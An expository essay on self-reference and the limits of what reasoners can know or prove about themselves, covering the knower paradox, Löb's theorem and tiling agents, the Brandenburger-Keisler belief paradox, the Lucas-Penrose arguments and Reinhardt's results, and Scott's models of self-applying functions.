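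A limit on observers can also come from the laws of motion, without any self-reference. In *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024) construct a deterministic, essentially classical theory in which observers are physical systems like any other. Observers learn about an object by interacting with it, and they have direct access only to their own positions, such as the angle of a pointer, not their own momenta. Fankhauser and colleagues prove that such an observer can learn the positions of two particles together, but never both the position and the momentum of one particle. The proof would no longer apply if observers also had direct access to their own momenta.

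## What a reasoner can believe about its own beliefs

A calculator that mispredicts itself is wrong about what it will do. A reasoner can also have beliefs about its own beliefs, and applying the diagonal construction to them can produce a contradiction even if nobody acts on a prediction.

### The knower paradox

If somebody knows the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence," then it is true, because people can only know what is true. But then nobody knows it, which is a contradiction. Hence nobody knows the sentence. That is what it states, so it is true, but anyone who has followed this proof now knows it.

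David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this *knower paradox* in 1960, using a slightly different sentence. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes it as a purified form of an older puzzle, in which a teacher announces an exam for some day next week and adds that the class won't know the day in advance. The pupils rule out Friday, because by Thursday evening they would know, and then rule out each earlier day by the same reasoning. The teacher gives the exam on Wednesday, and it surprises them. The knower paradox removes the days and keeps only the claim about what people know.

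In 1963 Montague turned the paradox into a theorem about formal theories. Take a theory that extends arithmetic and has a predicate K, where K(⌜φ⌝) means that the sentence φ is knowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four principles for K in its entry on self-reference:

- If φ is knowable, then φ.
- Every instance of that principle is itself knowable.
- Everything that arithmetic and logic alone can prove is knowable.
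- If "φ implies ψ" and φ are both knowable, then so is ψ.

Montague's theorem states that any such theory is inconsistent. The proof follows the paradox.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to "λ is not knowable".
2. If λ were knowable, it would be true, and so it would not be knowable. The theory therefore proves that λ is not knowable, and hence proves λ.
3. This argument used the equivalence from step 1, one instance of the principle that knowable sentences are true, and some logic. All of these are knowable, so λ is knowable too. This contradicts step 2.

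A truth predicate would satisfy all four principles, so Montague's theorem implies Tarski's. It is stronger because it also covers a K that misses most truths. Such a K still leads to a contradiction because Lawvere's proof requires the table to match the flipped diagonal at only one entry, and Montague's principles force K to agree with the truth at λ, whatever it does elsewhere.

Beliefs can be false, so the first principle does not hold for belief. But suppose a reasoner believes that all her beliefs are true, and let λ be a sentence equivalent to "she does not believe λ". She believes that if she believes λ, then λ is true, in which case she does not believe it. She concludes that she does not believe λ. This conclusion is equivalent to λ, so she now believes λ. If she notices this, she believes both that she believes λ and that she does not.

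*Languages with Self-Reference II* recalls results by Montague and Richmond Thomason against plausible formal accounts of knowledge and belief, and draws on the idea that an agent's beliefs change over time. This idea helps with some self-referential sentences. If λ is "she does not believe this sentence at noon", she can work out at 12:01 that λ is true and start believing it then without contradiction.

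### Knowledge as an operator

Logicians usually avoid the paradox by treating knowledge as an *operator*. A predicate such as K applies to the code of a sentence, whereas an operator applies to the sentence itself, as "not" does. The knowledge operator is written □, and □φ is a sentence meaning "the agent knows φ". In the usual interpretation, □φ is true if φ holds in every situation the agent considers possible.

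The standard logic of knowledge, S5, includes counterparts of all four of Montague's principles and is consistent. An agent who considers only the actual situation possible shows its consistency. This agent knows exactly what is true, so every axiom of S5 holds. Montague's proof fails in S5 because the language has no codes for its own sentences, and so no diagonal lemma to supply λ.

The drawback is that an operator has to be applied to a particular sentence. One can write "Ann knows that it is raining", but not "Ann knows something that Bob doesn't", because the second refers to sentences in general. "Everything Ann knows is true" has to be written as an infinite list of statements, one for each sentence.

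Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that operators don't offer protection by themselves either. For example, we can keep the operator of S5 but let the language express self-reference by adding a sentence letter q and the axiom that q is equivalent to ¬□q. If the agent knows q, then q is true and the agent does not know it, so the logic proves ¬□q and hence q. In S5 the agent knows everything the logic proves, so □q also follows, which contradicts ¬□q.

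One can also keep the predicate but apply Montague's principles to fewer sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1988 that the principles are consistent if they cover only *regular* sentences, which are translations of sentences from a logic with a knowledge operator. Under this restriction, the principles therefore let the predicate do little that the operator could not.

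### Löb's theorem

Provability in Peano arithmetic (PA) behaves like knowledge in some ways. PA proves its own versions of several of Montague's principles, but it cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Gödel's sentence states that it has no proof in PA. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that states that it does have a proof is provable. Three years later, Martin Löb showed that PA proves every such sentence.

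The answer follows from *Löb's theorem*: if PA proves "if A is provable, then A", then PA proves A. The outline below adapts the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* and uses the same three conditions on provability as the proof of the second incompleteness theorem.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "if B is provable, then A".
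2. PA can reason as follows. Suppose B is provable. Then "if B is provable, then A" is provable, and so is "B is provable". Hence A is provable.
3. PA also proves, by assumption, that if A is provable, then A. Together with step 2, this shows in PA that if B is provable, then A.
4. That statement is equivalent to B, so PA proves B.
5. PA therefore also proves that B is provable, and by step 3 it proves A.

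The sentence B resembles "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. In PA, the argument needs the assumption that PA proves "if A is provable in PA, then A". If A is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem becomes the second incompleteness theorem.

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that any sentence that refers to itself only inside claims about provability, as B does, is equivalent to one without self-reference. For example, "this sentence is not provable" is equivalent to "PA is consistent", and "this sentence is provable" is equivalent to 0 = 0. B is equivalent to "if A is provable, then A", so the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof amounts to a claim that PA's proofs of A can be trusted.

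Löb's theorem limits self-trust. It shows that a theory that meets the three conditions can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it already proves φ. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves that there are infinitely many twin primes, then there are infinitely many" only if PA proves that there are infinitely many twin primes. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every sentence φ, because it would then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

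We can extend PA by adding, for each sentence A, the axiom "if PA proves A, then A". The resulting theory is stronger, but it does not prove the corresponding statements about its own proofs for every A. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that no consistent extension allows one, for every A, to infer A from the provability of A in that same extension.

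The same work describes a problem for a machine that acts only on what it can prove. Suppose the machine proves that either A is true or A is provable. Anyone who trusts its proofs can conclude A in either case, but the machine may be unable to. This happens in PA when A is the statement that PA is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA proves that either PA is consistent or PA proves its own consistency. If PA is Σ₁-sound, it proves neither alternative. So it doesn't help to let the machine also act on a proof that A is provable.

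### Machines that must trust their successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the problem to AI in 2013. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The name comes from the repeating pattern this creates.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, but it can read the successor's program and see that it will act only if T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the agent must infer "the action is safe" from "T proves that the action is safe", for actions it has not examined. Löb's theorem blocks this inference unless the agent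 can already prove that those actions are safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each later theory add axioms stating that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on. The fifth descendant uses plain PA and cannot approve a successor like itself. Each generation can prove less than the one before, even if it runs on better hardware.

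The agent could also lower its standard and require only a proof that the successor will not act without a proof of safety. The agent can derive this from the successor's program. An outsider who trusts T can then conclude that the successor is safe, but the agent still cannot prove this in T.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief when the agents they describe can reason about self-referential sentences. The standard logic of belief, KD45, allows an agent's beliefs to be false but requires them to be consistent, and the agent believes that they are consistent. By the argument behind the second incompleteness theorem, such an agent then believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker sets of axioms that avoid the problem. Any such repair means giving up something, such as the agent's general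 confidence in its beliefs, its awareness of what it believes, or its ability to draw every logical conclusion from its beliefs.

Another response is to stop requiring proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. This alone does not show that such agents will trust their successors, but the paper sketches results to that effect for agents that maximize expected utility. These results use versions of *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

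This seems the more promising direction, because people and organizations rarely demand proof before they delegate. An engineer can hand a control system to a colleague with the same training without first proving that all the colleague's conclusions will be true. The Löbian obstacle limits agents that require certainty from a single formal theory, but little follows from it about how much confidence an agent can reasonably place in a successor.

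Löb's theorem implies that two programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that the other will cooperate. PA can prove that if "both cooperate" is provable in PA, then both cooperate, because each program would find the proof it needs. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate, so each program finds a proof and cooperates. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives a similar result for programs with a limited search.

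### Ann, Bob and an impossible belief

Game theorists need to describe what players believe about each other's beliefs. For instance, whether Ann should expect Bob to act rationally depends on what she thinks he believes about her. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler found a paradox in such descriptions that requires two people.

The paradox depends on the difference between believing and assuming. A player's *assumption* is her strongest belief, the one that implies all her others. If Ann thinks that Bob might be at home or at the office, and rules out everywhere else, she assumes that he is at home or at the office. She also believes that he is at home, at the office or at the gym, but she doesn't assume it. The impossible belief is:

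> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- Suppose she does. As she sees it, Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. She does believe that, so in her view his assumption is right, and she does not believe it is wrong.
- Suppose she does not. As she sees it, Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. She doesn't believe that, so in her view his assumption is wrong, and she does believe it is wrong.

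This informal version relies on Ann knowing her own beliefs, but the formal version needs only each player's beliefs about the other. A *belief model* has a set of states for Ann and a set of states for Bob. In each of their states, a player considers a nonempty set of the other player's states possible. The player *believes* a statement about the other player if it is true of every state in that set, and *assumes* it if the set contains exactly the states of which it is true.

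Call a state of Ann's *unseen* if none of the Bob-states it sees see it back. This condition replaces "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Now suppose that in some state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes her state is unseen. Then every Bob-state that x sees will see all the unseen Ann-states and no others. If x is unseen, those Bob-states see x, so x is not unseen. If x is not unseen, one of those Bob-states sees x, and since it sees only unseen states, x is unseen. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such state exists.

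A belief model is *complete* for a language if some state of Ann's assumes each statement about Bob that the language can express and that is true of at least one of his states, and vice versa. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which has "and", "or", "not", and quantifiers over states. Every model has a *hole*, a possible statement about one player that the other never assumes. They narrow its location to a short list:

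- a statement that is always true;
- Bob rules out nothing;
- Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing;
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing;
- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong;
- Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

The list includes the simpler statements because a statement that is never true doesn't count as a hole. If there are no holes at the simpler statements, some state of Ann's must be unseen, and the paradox then produces a hole at one of the last two statements.

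Counting is enough to show that small models leave out some possible assumptions. In one of Brandenburger and Keisler's examples, each player has two strategies and two *types*, where a type fixes what the player believes. Bob therefore has four states, which form 15 nonempty sets, but Ann's two types can assume at most two of them. An infinite model with a countable language may have enough states to assume every expressible statement, so counting no longer shows that any are left out.

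The theorem limits models meant to include every possible belief. It does not identify an ordinary belief that a real person in Ann's position cannot hold, and a model can have a hole simply because everyone in it rules something out.

### From two people to one table

In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, Samson Abramsky and Jonathan Zvesper reduce the paradox to Lawvere's theorem by defining a table R whose rows and inputs are both Ann's states. Bob's states are used only to define the entries, with R(x, z) being yes if x sees some Bob-state that sees z. The diagonal entry R(x, x) is then yes exactly if x is not unseen.

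The reduction assumes that for each statement p about Ann's states in some class, Ann has a state c that meets three conditions:

1. Every Bob-state that c sees sees only Ann-states of which p is true.
2. Every Bob-state that c sees sees all such Ann-states.
3. c sees at least one Bob-state.

Under these conditions, row c of the table represents p. If R(c, z) is yes, some Bob-state that c sees also sees z, so p is true of z by condition 1. Conversely, suppose p is true of z. By condition 3, c sees some Bob-state, and by condition 2 that state sees z, so R(c, z) is yes. If every p in the class has such a row, the table meets Lawvere's condition. Now let p be "R(x, x) is no", meaning that x is unseen. If p is in the class, some row c represents it, and R(c, c) has to be yes exactly when it is no.

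These conditions don't require Ann's beliefs to be true, or either player to know their own beliefs. Together, conditions 1 and 2 mean that Ann believes Bob *assumes* p. If Bob merely believed p, condition 2 could fail, and the row for c might contain a no where p is true. Brandenburger and Keisler show that the weaker requirement, which asks only for belief, is easy to meet. Suppose Ann has as many types as Bob has states, the two are paired one to one, and each type sees only its partner. Every nonempty set of Bob's states contains some type's partner, so that type believes it. If the same is done for Bob, each player can believe every possible statement about the other.

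The argument also works for longer chains, such as Ann believing that Bob believes that Carol assumes something about Ann. Each link passes the representation of p back to the previous person, provided that no one in the chain is thought to rule out everything. With no intermediaries, Ann assumes p about her own states, which is Lawvere's condition. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* presents a variant without self-reference, so self-reference may not be essential to such paradoxes.

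Abramsky and Zvesper need only "and" and "there exists" to show that the table represents p. The argument uses negation only as the map on the answers, so a language without negation may avoid the contradiction. Brandenburger and Keisler construct models that are complete for a language with "and", "or", quantifiers, belief and assumption, but no "not". Abramsky and Zvesper obtain other complete models by restricting which sets of states the players can assume. For example, if the players can assume exactly the finite sets, the unseen states form an infinite set, so no player has to assume it.

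Game theorists have practical reasons to want complete models, because some explanations of how rational players come to discard bad strategies require the model to contain every relevant belief. Brandenburger and Keisler therefore leave open whether some logic can express rationality and beliefs about it, have complete models for every game, and still support the standard predictions of how people will play.

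## The view that human minds escape the limit

The limits described so far apply to any reasoner that meets certain conditions, human or not. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem separates people from machines, because a person can see the truth of a sentence that a given machine cannot prove. Ernest Nagel and James Newman had suggested something similar in 1956, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took up the idea in 1989. Raatikainen lists many logicians, beginning with Gödel and Turing, who have found such arguments flawed. Searching for the flaw has led to exact results about what a knower can know about itself.

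### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) counts something as a machine only if it has a definite, finite number of types of operation and initial assumptions.

1. We can write down a machine's assumptions and operations as the axioms and rules of a formal theory. The arithmetical sentences that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that theory.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, its theory has a Gödel sentence G, which is equivalent to "G has no proof in this theory". The machine cannot produce G.
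3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person is not that machine.
5. This holds for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who holds that minds are machines, names a machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence as an axiom, the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time. Lucas replies that the mechanist needs a single machine that equals the mind, and that every candidate fails. For him, one sentence that a person can see is true but the machine cannot prove is enough to show that the two differ, even if the machine is better in nearly every other respect.

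The mechanist can also build a machine that keeps adding its own Gödel sentences forever. Lucas points out that a finite rule generates these additions, so the theory that contains all of them still has a Gödel sentence. One can add that sentence too and continue. According to Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Turing showed in 1939 that continuing this process far enough past the first infinity of steps proves every true sentence of the form "every number has this checkable property". But no program can lay out all the stages in advance. To stay ahead of every machine, a person would have to recognize ever more complex stages as legitimate, and Lucas gives no reason to think people always can.

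### The missing premise

The main gap is in step 3. In 1960, Hilary Putnam objected to Nagel and Newman's version of the argument. He argued that Gödel's proof shows only that if the theory is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this too, as the proof of the second incompleteness theorem showed. To go beyond the machine, the person must know that the machine is consistent.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to find out whether a theorem-proving machine is consistent. Suppose the machine's axioms are those of Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Logicians can restate the hypothesis as a claim that every number has a certain checkable property. If it is false, PA can verify a counterexample, so the machine is inconsistent. If it is true, all the machine's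 axioms are true, so the machine is consistent. Finding out whether the machine is consistent therefore requires settling the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when Koellner wrote.

A proof found with the help of AI settled it in November 2026, but the same reasoning applies to every claim of this form, including the claim that a given program never halts. A mind that could tell whether each theory is consistent could therefore solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. Lucas cannot assume that minds have this ability without assuming his conclusion.

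Lucas saw that consistency was a problem. Putnam had suggested in conversation that people are inconsistent machines, which have no unprovable Gödel sentence because an inconsistent theory proves everything. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes that they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. People can also give informal reasons for thinking themselves consistent, and they must assume it to think at all. These are good reasons for people to trust their own reasoning, but step 3 requires the machine to be consistent, and people can extend that trust to the machine only if they know that it reasons exactly as they do.

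In 1967 Paul Benacerraf concluded that a person may be a machine without being able to know which one. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds this unsurprising. If a formal theory captures a person's reasoning, it may be as complicated as the brain, and introspection will not reveal it. A brain scan might, but the person would then know the theory from the scan and not from mathematical reasoning alone. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from learning about itself from outside evidence either.

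Penrose argued that mathematicians would recognize the axioms and rules of their own theory as valid, since they would not rely on rules they found doubtful. Chalmers replies that a program need not contain anything that looks like axioms and rules. There is always a theory whose theorems match the program's output, but a single "rule" of that theory might be as complex as a whole neural network. People could reason reliably in accordance with such a rule and still be unable to recognize it as valid when they saw it written down.

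Artemov rejects a different premise, arguing that a machine can verify its own consistency using selector proofs. His claim is disputed, but Putnam's and Benacerraf's replies do not depend on it.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, by Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), makes the missing premise explicit in a theorem about AI. The theorem concerns a system A that judges whether programs always halt and may answer "don't know". A is *accurate* if it is never wrong, and people *trust* it if they assume it is accurate. In the simplest case, A always gives some answer. Suppose a program runs A on its own code, loops forever if A answers that it halts, and halts otherwise. An accurate A cannot answer that this program halts, so the program halts. Anyone who trusts A can prove that the program halts, even though A cannot give that answer.

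Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no accurate and trusted system A can solve every problem that people can provably solve. They distinguish this from Lucas's and Penrose's claim that people surpass all machines. The proof assumes that A is accurate, and a second program that makes the same assumption can prove the same thing. If A is inaccurate, the program in the proof may run forever, and the people who trusted A will be wrong.

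### Penrose's new argument

Penrose gave another argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It assumes only that I know my own mathematical reasoning to be *sound*, meaning that it leads only to true conclusions. It does not require anyone to examine a machine and see that it is consistent. Penrose (1996) restates the argument in a reply to critics, roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a formal theory F captures all the methods of proof available to me.
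2. My methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F together with the statement "I am F". We have supposed that this statement is true, so F′ is also sound, and its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, using only my own methods. F′ contains those methods and that supposition, so it should be able to derive G(F′) too.
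6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal theory.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than the earlier ones but, following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, finds the problem in step 2. Suppose a reasoner is certain that its beliefs are consistent. Suppose it also knows what it believes and can draw simple conclusions, in the sense of the three conditions used to prove the second incompleteness theorem. The same proof then shows that its beliefs are inconsistent. None of the conditions requires the beliefs to come from a program, so the contradiction would also arise for a mind that was not a machine. Penrose attributes the contradiction to the supposition that I am F, but the certainty that I am consistent leads to a contradiction without that supposition.

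Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if we restrict what the reasoner may assert. His example is a reasoner that asserts only claims that particular programs never halt, and is right about all of them. It can privately believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because the sentence that caused the contradiction, "I do not believe this sentence", is not a claim that a program never halts. Penrose notes that no program could be such a reasoner.

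The restriction does not help if the reasoner is a machine that knows its own program, which is the case that matters to the mechanist. The machine's consistency is the claim that a search through its proofs for 0 = 1 never halts. This is a claim of the permitted kind, so the second incompleteness theorem applies again. Penrose concludes that people are not machines, but a mechanist can conclude that a machine that learned its own program would have to become less certain of its own soundness. Nobody has been shown a formal theory of their own reasoning, so we have no evidence that a person would avoid the same loss of certainty.

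Feferman criticizes the logic in Penrose's book, which uses "sound" in two senses. In some places, it means only that a theory proves no false sentence of the form "every number has this checkable property", which is equivalent to consistency. In others, it means that every arithmetical sentence the theory proves is true. By Tarski's theorem, a consistent theory cannot define truth for all its own sentences.

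Penrose also wrote that a consistent theory remains consistent when we add its Gödel sentence. Feferman's counterexample is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" added. This theory is consistent if PA is. But adding its Gödel sentence amounts to adding that the theory is consistent, which implies that PA is consistent and so contradicts the false axiom. A sound theory does remain consistent when we add its Gödel sentence.

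Penrose accepted these corrections and said the narrower sense of soundness was enough for his argument. Feferman agreed that the errors alone did not defeat it. He also thought it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but said Penrose's argument did nothing to support that opinion.

Penrose later looked for a process in the physics of the brain that no computer could simulate, and proposed it as the basis of consciousness. The view that consciousness requires some non-computable ability is still current. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes it among 14 challenges to the idea that digital systems could be conscious.

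### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more careful conclusion about idealized minds, which have unlimited time and no lapses of attention. The idealization is necessary because real people will only ever prove finitely many theorems, and a program could list them all. Call a sentence *absolutely provable* if an idealized human mind could prove it, and assume that all such sentences are true.

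Suppose a machine produces exactly the absolutely provable sentences of arithmetic. Everything it produces is true, so it is consistent, and it therefore fails to prove at least one truth, such as the statement of its own consistency. It does not prove the negation of that statement either, because the negation is false. Since the machine proves exactly what the idealized mind can prove, no human could prove or refute the statement.

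*Gödel's disjunction* is the conclusion that either no machine matches the idealized human mind in mathematics, or there are questions about whole numbers that no human mind could ever settle, or both. Gödel thought the first would mean that the mind is more than the brain. He thought the second would mean that mathematics is not a human creation, because creators know everything about what they create. That premise is doubtful, since people invented chess without knowing how a perfectly played game would end.

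Gödel believed the first alternative and rejected the second, but claimed to have proved only the disjunction. He added that if the mind were equivalent to a machine, it would be unable to understand its own workings completely and would mistake this inability for inexhaustible power. A mechanist would therefore also expect Lucas's experience of always being able to outdo the machine.

### Knowing that one is a machine

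In the 1980s, William Reinhardt turned these ideas into theorems. Koellner presents them in a formal theory called EAT, which consists of PA, Tarski's principles of truth and an operator K, where Kφ means that φ is absolutely provable, or knowable for short. It has four principles for K:

- Every truth of logic is knowable.
- If "φ implies ψ" and φ are both knowable, then so is ψ.
- If φ is knowable, then φ is true.
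- If φ is knowable, then it is knowable that φ is knowable.

The axioms of EAT are themselves knowable. K is an operator rather than a predicate, because a predicate that obeyed these principles would bring back the knower paradox. The first principle is very generous, since most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner grants it to help the opponents of mechanism, because the more a mind can know, the easier it should be to show that it surpasses every machine.

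Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. EAT can also express three distinct versions of mechanism, the view that some machine produces exactly the knowable sentences of arithmetic.

| Claim | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | consistent with EAT (Reinhardt) |
| It is knowable that some machine matches the mind | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | consistent with EAT (Timothy Carlson, 2000) |
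| Some particular machine is such that it is knowable that it matches the mind | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | contradicts EAT (Reinhardt) |

The last claim fails because it leads to a contradiction. Suppose it is knowable that machine e matches the mind. It is also knowable that everything knowable is true, so it is knowable that machine e produces only truths and is therefore consistent. Since the machine produces everything knowable in arithmetic, it must produce the statement of its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent machine with enough arithmetic can do that.

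Carlson's theorem is much harder to prove, but the idea is familiar. Someone can know that one of the keys on a ring opens the door without knowing which one. In the same way, the principles of EAT allow an idealized mathematician to know that she is a machine, but not to know which one. This makes Benacerraf's reply precise. Koellner suggests that opponents of mechanism may have found a correct argument against the third claim and mistaken it for one against the first.

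EAT cannot establish the first claim either. If we read "knowable" as "true", its principles for K all hold, and no machine produces every truth of arithmetic. Another of Reinhardt's theorems extends the limit beyond machines. Take any collection of sentences definable in the language of the theory, whether or not a program could list it. Suppose that, for each sentence, it is knowable that the sentence is true if it belongs to the collection. Then some knowable sentence is missing from the collection. So a mind that surpassed every machine still could not give a definition that it knew to cover exactly what it can know.

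Penrose's new argument needs more than EAT, because it applies the concept of truth to reasoning about truth. In a sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) studies the argument in the theory DTK, whose truth predicate can apply to sentences that contain that predicate. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half of it, and Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. The result still holds when Koellner strengthens the principles about knowability.

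Penrose's argument still has partial defenders. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2021) examines the two steps that Koellner rejects. Each step applies a rule about truth or knowability to a sentence that, according to Koellner, has no determinate truth value. The article argues that both steps become legitimate if one reads the sentences as statements about arithmetical formulas, although Penrose's argument as a whole remains partly inconclusive.

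A different theory of truth does yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018) uses a theory called KF, in which an "or" sentence is true only if one of its parts is true. Let λ be the liar sentence, "λ is not true". Suppose the idealized mind proves exactly the theorems of some formal theory with ordinary logic. That theory proves "λ or not λ", so the mind does too. Everything the mind proves is true, so this sentence is true, which means either λ or its negation is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction in KF, so no such theory proves exactly what the mind proves.

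Stern acknowledges that KF proves some sentences that it also proves to be untrue, and that it cannot prove that the conclusion "the mind is not a machine" is true. The argument also covers only machines that accept every theorem of ordinary logic, and it rules them out because they accept "λ or not λ". It does not identify any sentence that a person can prove and a machine cannot, so it falls far short of what Lucas set out to show.

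### Mathematical insight and the proofs of 2026

Lucas's argument is appealing partly because of an informal idea that mathematical discovery takes insight and that a mechanical procedure cannot have it. Lucas called a mechanical model of the mind "essentially 'dead'" and contrasted it with the living mind. The events of 2026 count heavily against this idea. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's refutation, which came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its internal Claude models had found the core algorithm for a refutation with no human input. Claude runs on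 computers, so if finding that algorithm took insight, computation can produce it.

Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might begin to have a mind of its own, but said that it would then no longer be a machine. He used "machine" to mean something whose operation we can understand in terms of its parts, each of which either follows fixed rules or chooses at random among definite options. A language model fits that description because its individual steps are ordinary arithmetic, with some random choices of the next word, even if it is hard to understand what those steps do together.

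Lucas's argument in principle is unaffected, because he had conceded from the start that machines might outdo people in nearly everything. A machine that had proved every theorem in the mathematical literature would still have its own Gödel sentence if it corresponded to a consistent formal theory. The new proofs don't help Lucas either, since they give no reason to think that people can recognize the consistency of every consistent machine. An AI model can follow Gödel's proof for PA and, if it takes PA to be consistent, accept PA's Gödel sentence on the same grounds as a person does. Lucas's argument requires that people can do this for a theory that captures their own reasoning, and no one has ever had such a theory to test.

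## Self-description that leaves some questions unanswered

Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that machines fall short of minds. The diagonal argument behind that theorem can also guide someone building a system that represents itself. Lawvere's theorem leads to a contradiction only if some permitted map changes every answer. A designer can therefore choose answers and permitted functions that exclude any such map, then look for a table with a row for every permitted function.

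Declaring that awkward questions have no answer does not guarantee consistency. In 1932 Alonzo Church published a logical system in which any expression could apply to any other, including itself. According to *Lambda calculus*, Church hoped that expressions like the one in Russell's paradox would simply lack a truth value. Three years later, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that the system was inconsistent. The part that deals only with functions, now called the lambda calculus, survived, but for decades nobody could interpret its self-applying expressions as ordinary functions. Dana Scott found a way in November 1969, soon after writing a paper that argued against such calculi. Scott's first model, which nLab's *reflexive object* outlines, starts with a space, takes the functions on it, then the functions on those, and so on, and ends with the limit of the series.

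### Functions that need only finite information

Scott's *Data Types as Lattices* (1976) gives a more concrete model in which the descriptions, inputs and answers are all sets of whole numbers. One can picture an input as a possibly endless stream of numbers. At any moment, a machine processing the stream has read only finitely many of them, and it cannot erase what it has printed.

Scott therefore permits a function f only if, for every input b, a number n belongs to f(b) exactly when n belongs to f(u) for some finite part u of b. Scott calls such functions *continuous*. Adding numbers to the input of a continuous function never removes a number from the output, but some functions with this property are not continuous. One example is the function that outputs {0} for every infinite input and the empty set for every finite one. It is not continuous because no finite part of an infinite input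 produces the 0.

Allowing only continuous functions also removes an obstacle that Cantor's theorem creates. There are more functions from sets of whole numbers to sets of whole numbers than there are such sets, so most of these functions could not have a description of their own. Scott notes that there are only as many continuous functions as there are real numbers, and there are equally many sets of whole numbers.

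### Sets of instructions

In Scott's model, each number in a set codes an instruction of the form "output n once the input contains u", where u is a finite set. If c is the sum of 2^i for every i in u, the instruction's code is (c + n)(c + n + 1)/2 + n. Every whole number codes exactly one instruction.

Higuchi works through an example. For "always output 4", u is empty, so c is 0 and the code is 4 × 5/2 + 4 = 14. For "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2", c is 2 + 4 = 6 and the code is 13 × 14/2 + 7 = 98. The set a = {14, 98} consists of these two instructions, and its row of the representation table includes these entries:

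| Input b | Output E(a, b) |
|---|---|
| nothing | {4} |
| {1} | {4} |
| {1, 2} | {4, 7} |
| {1, 2, 9} | {4, 7} |
| {14, 98}, which is a itself | {4} |

The last entry, which is on the diagonal, lacks a 7 because a contains neither 1 nor 2. Other sets contain numbers that trigger their own instructions. The number 0 codes "always output 0", and 26 codes "output 5 once the input contains 0", so the set {0, 26} outputs both 0 and 5 when given itself as input.

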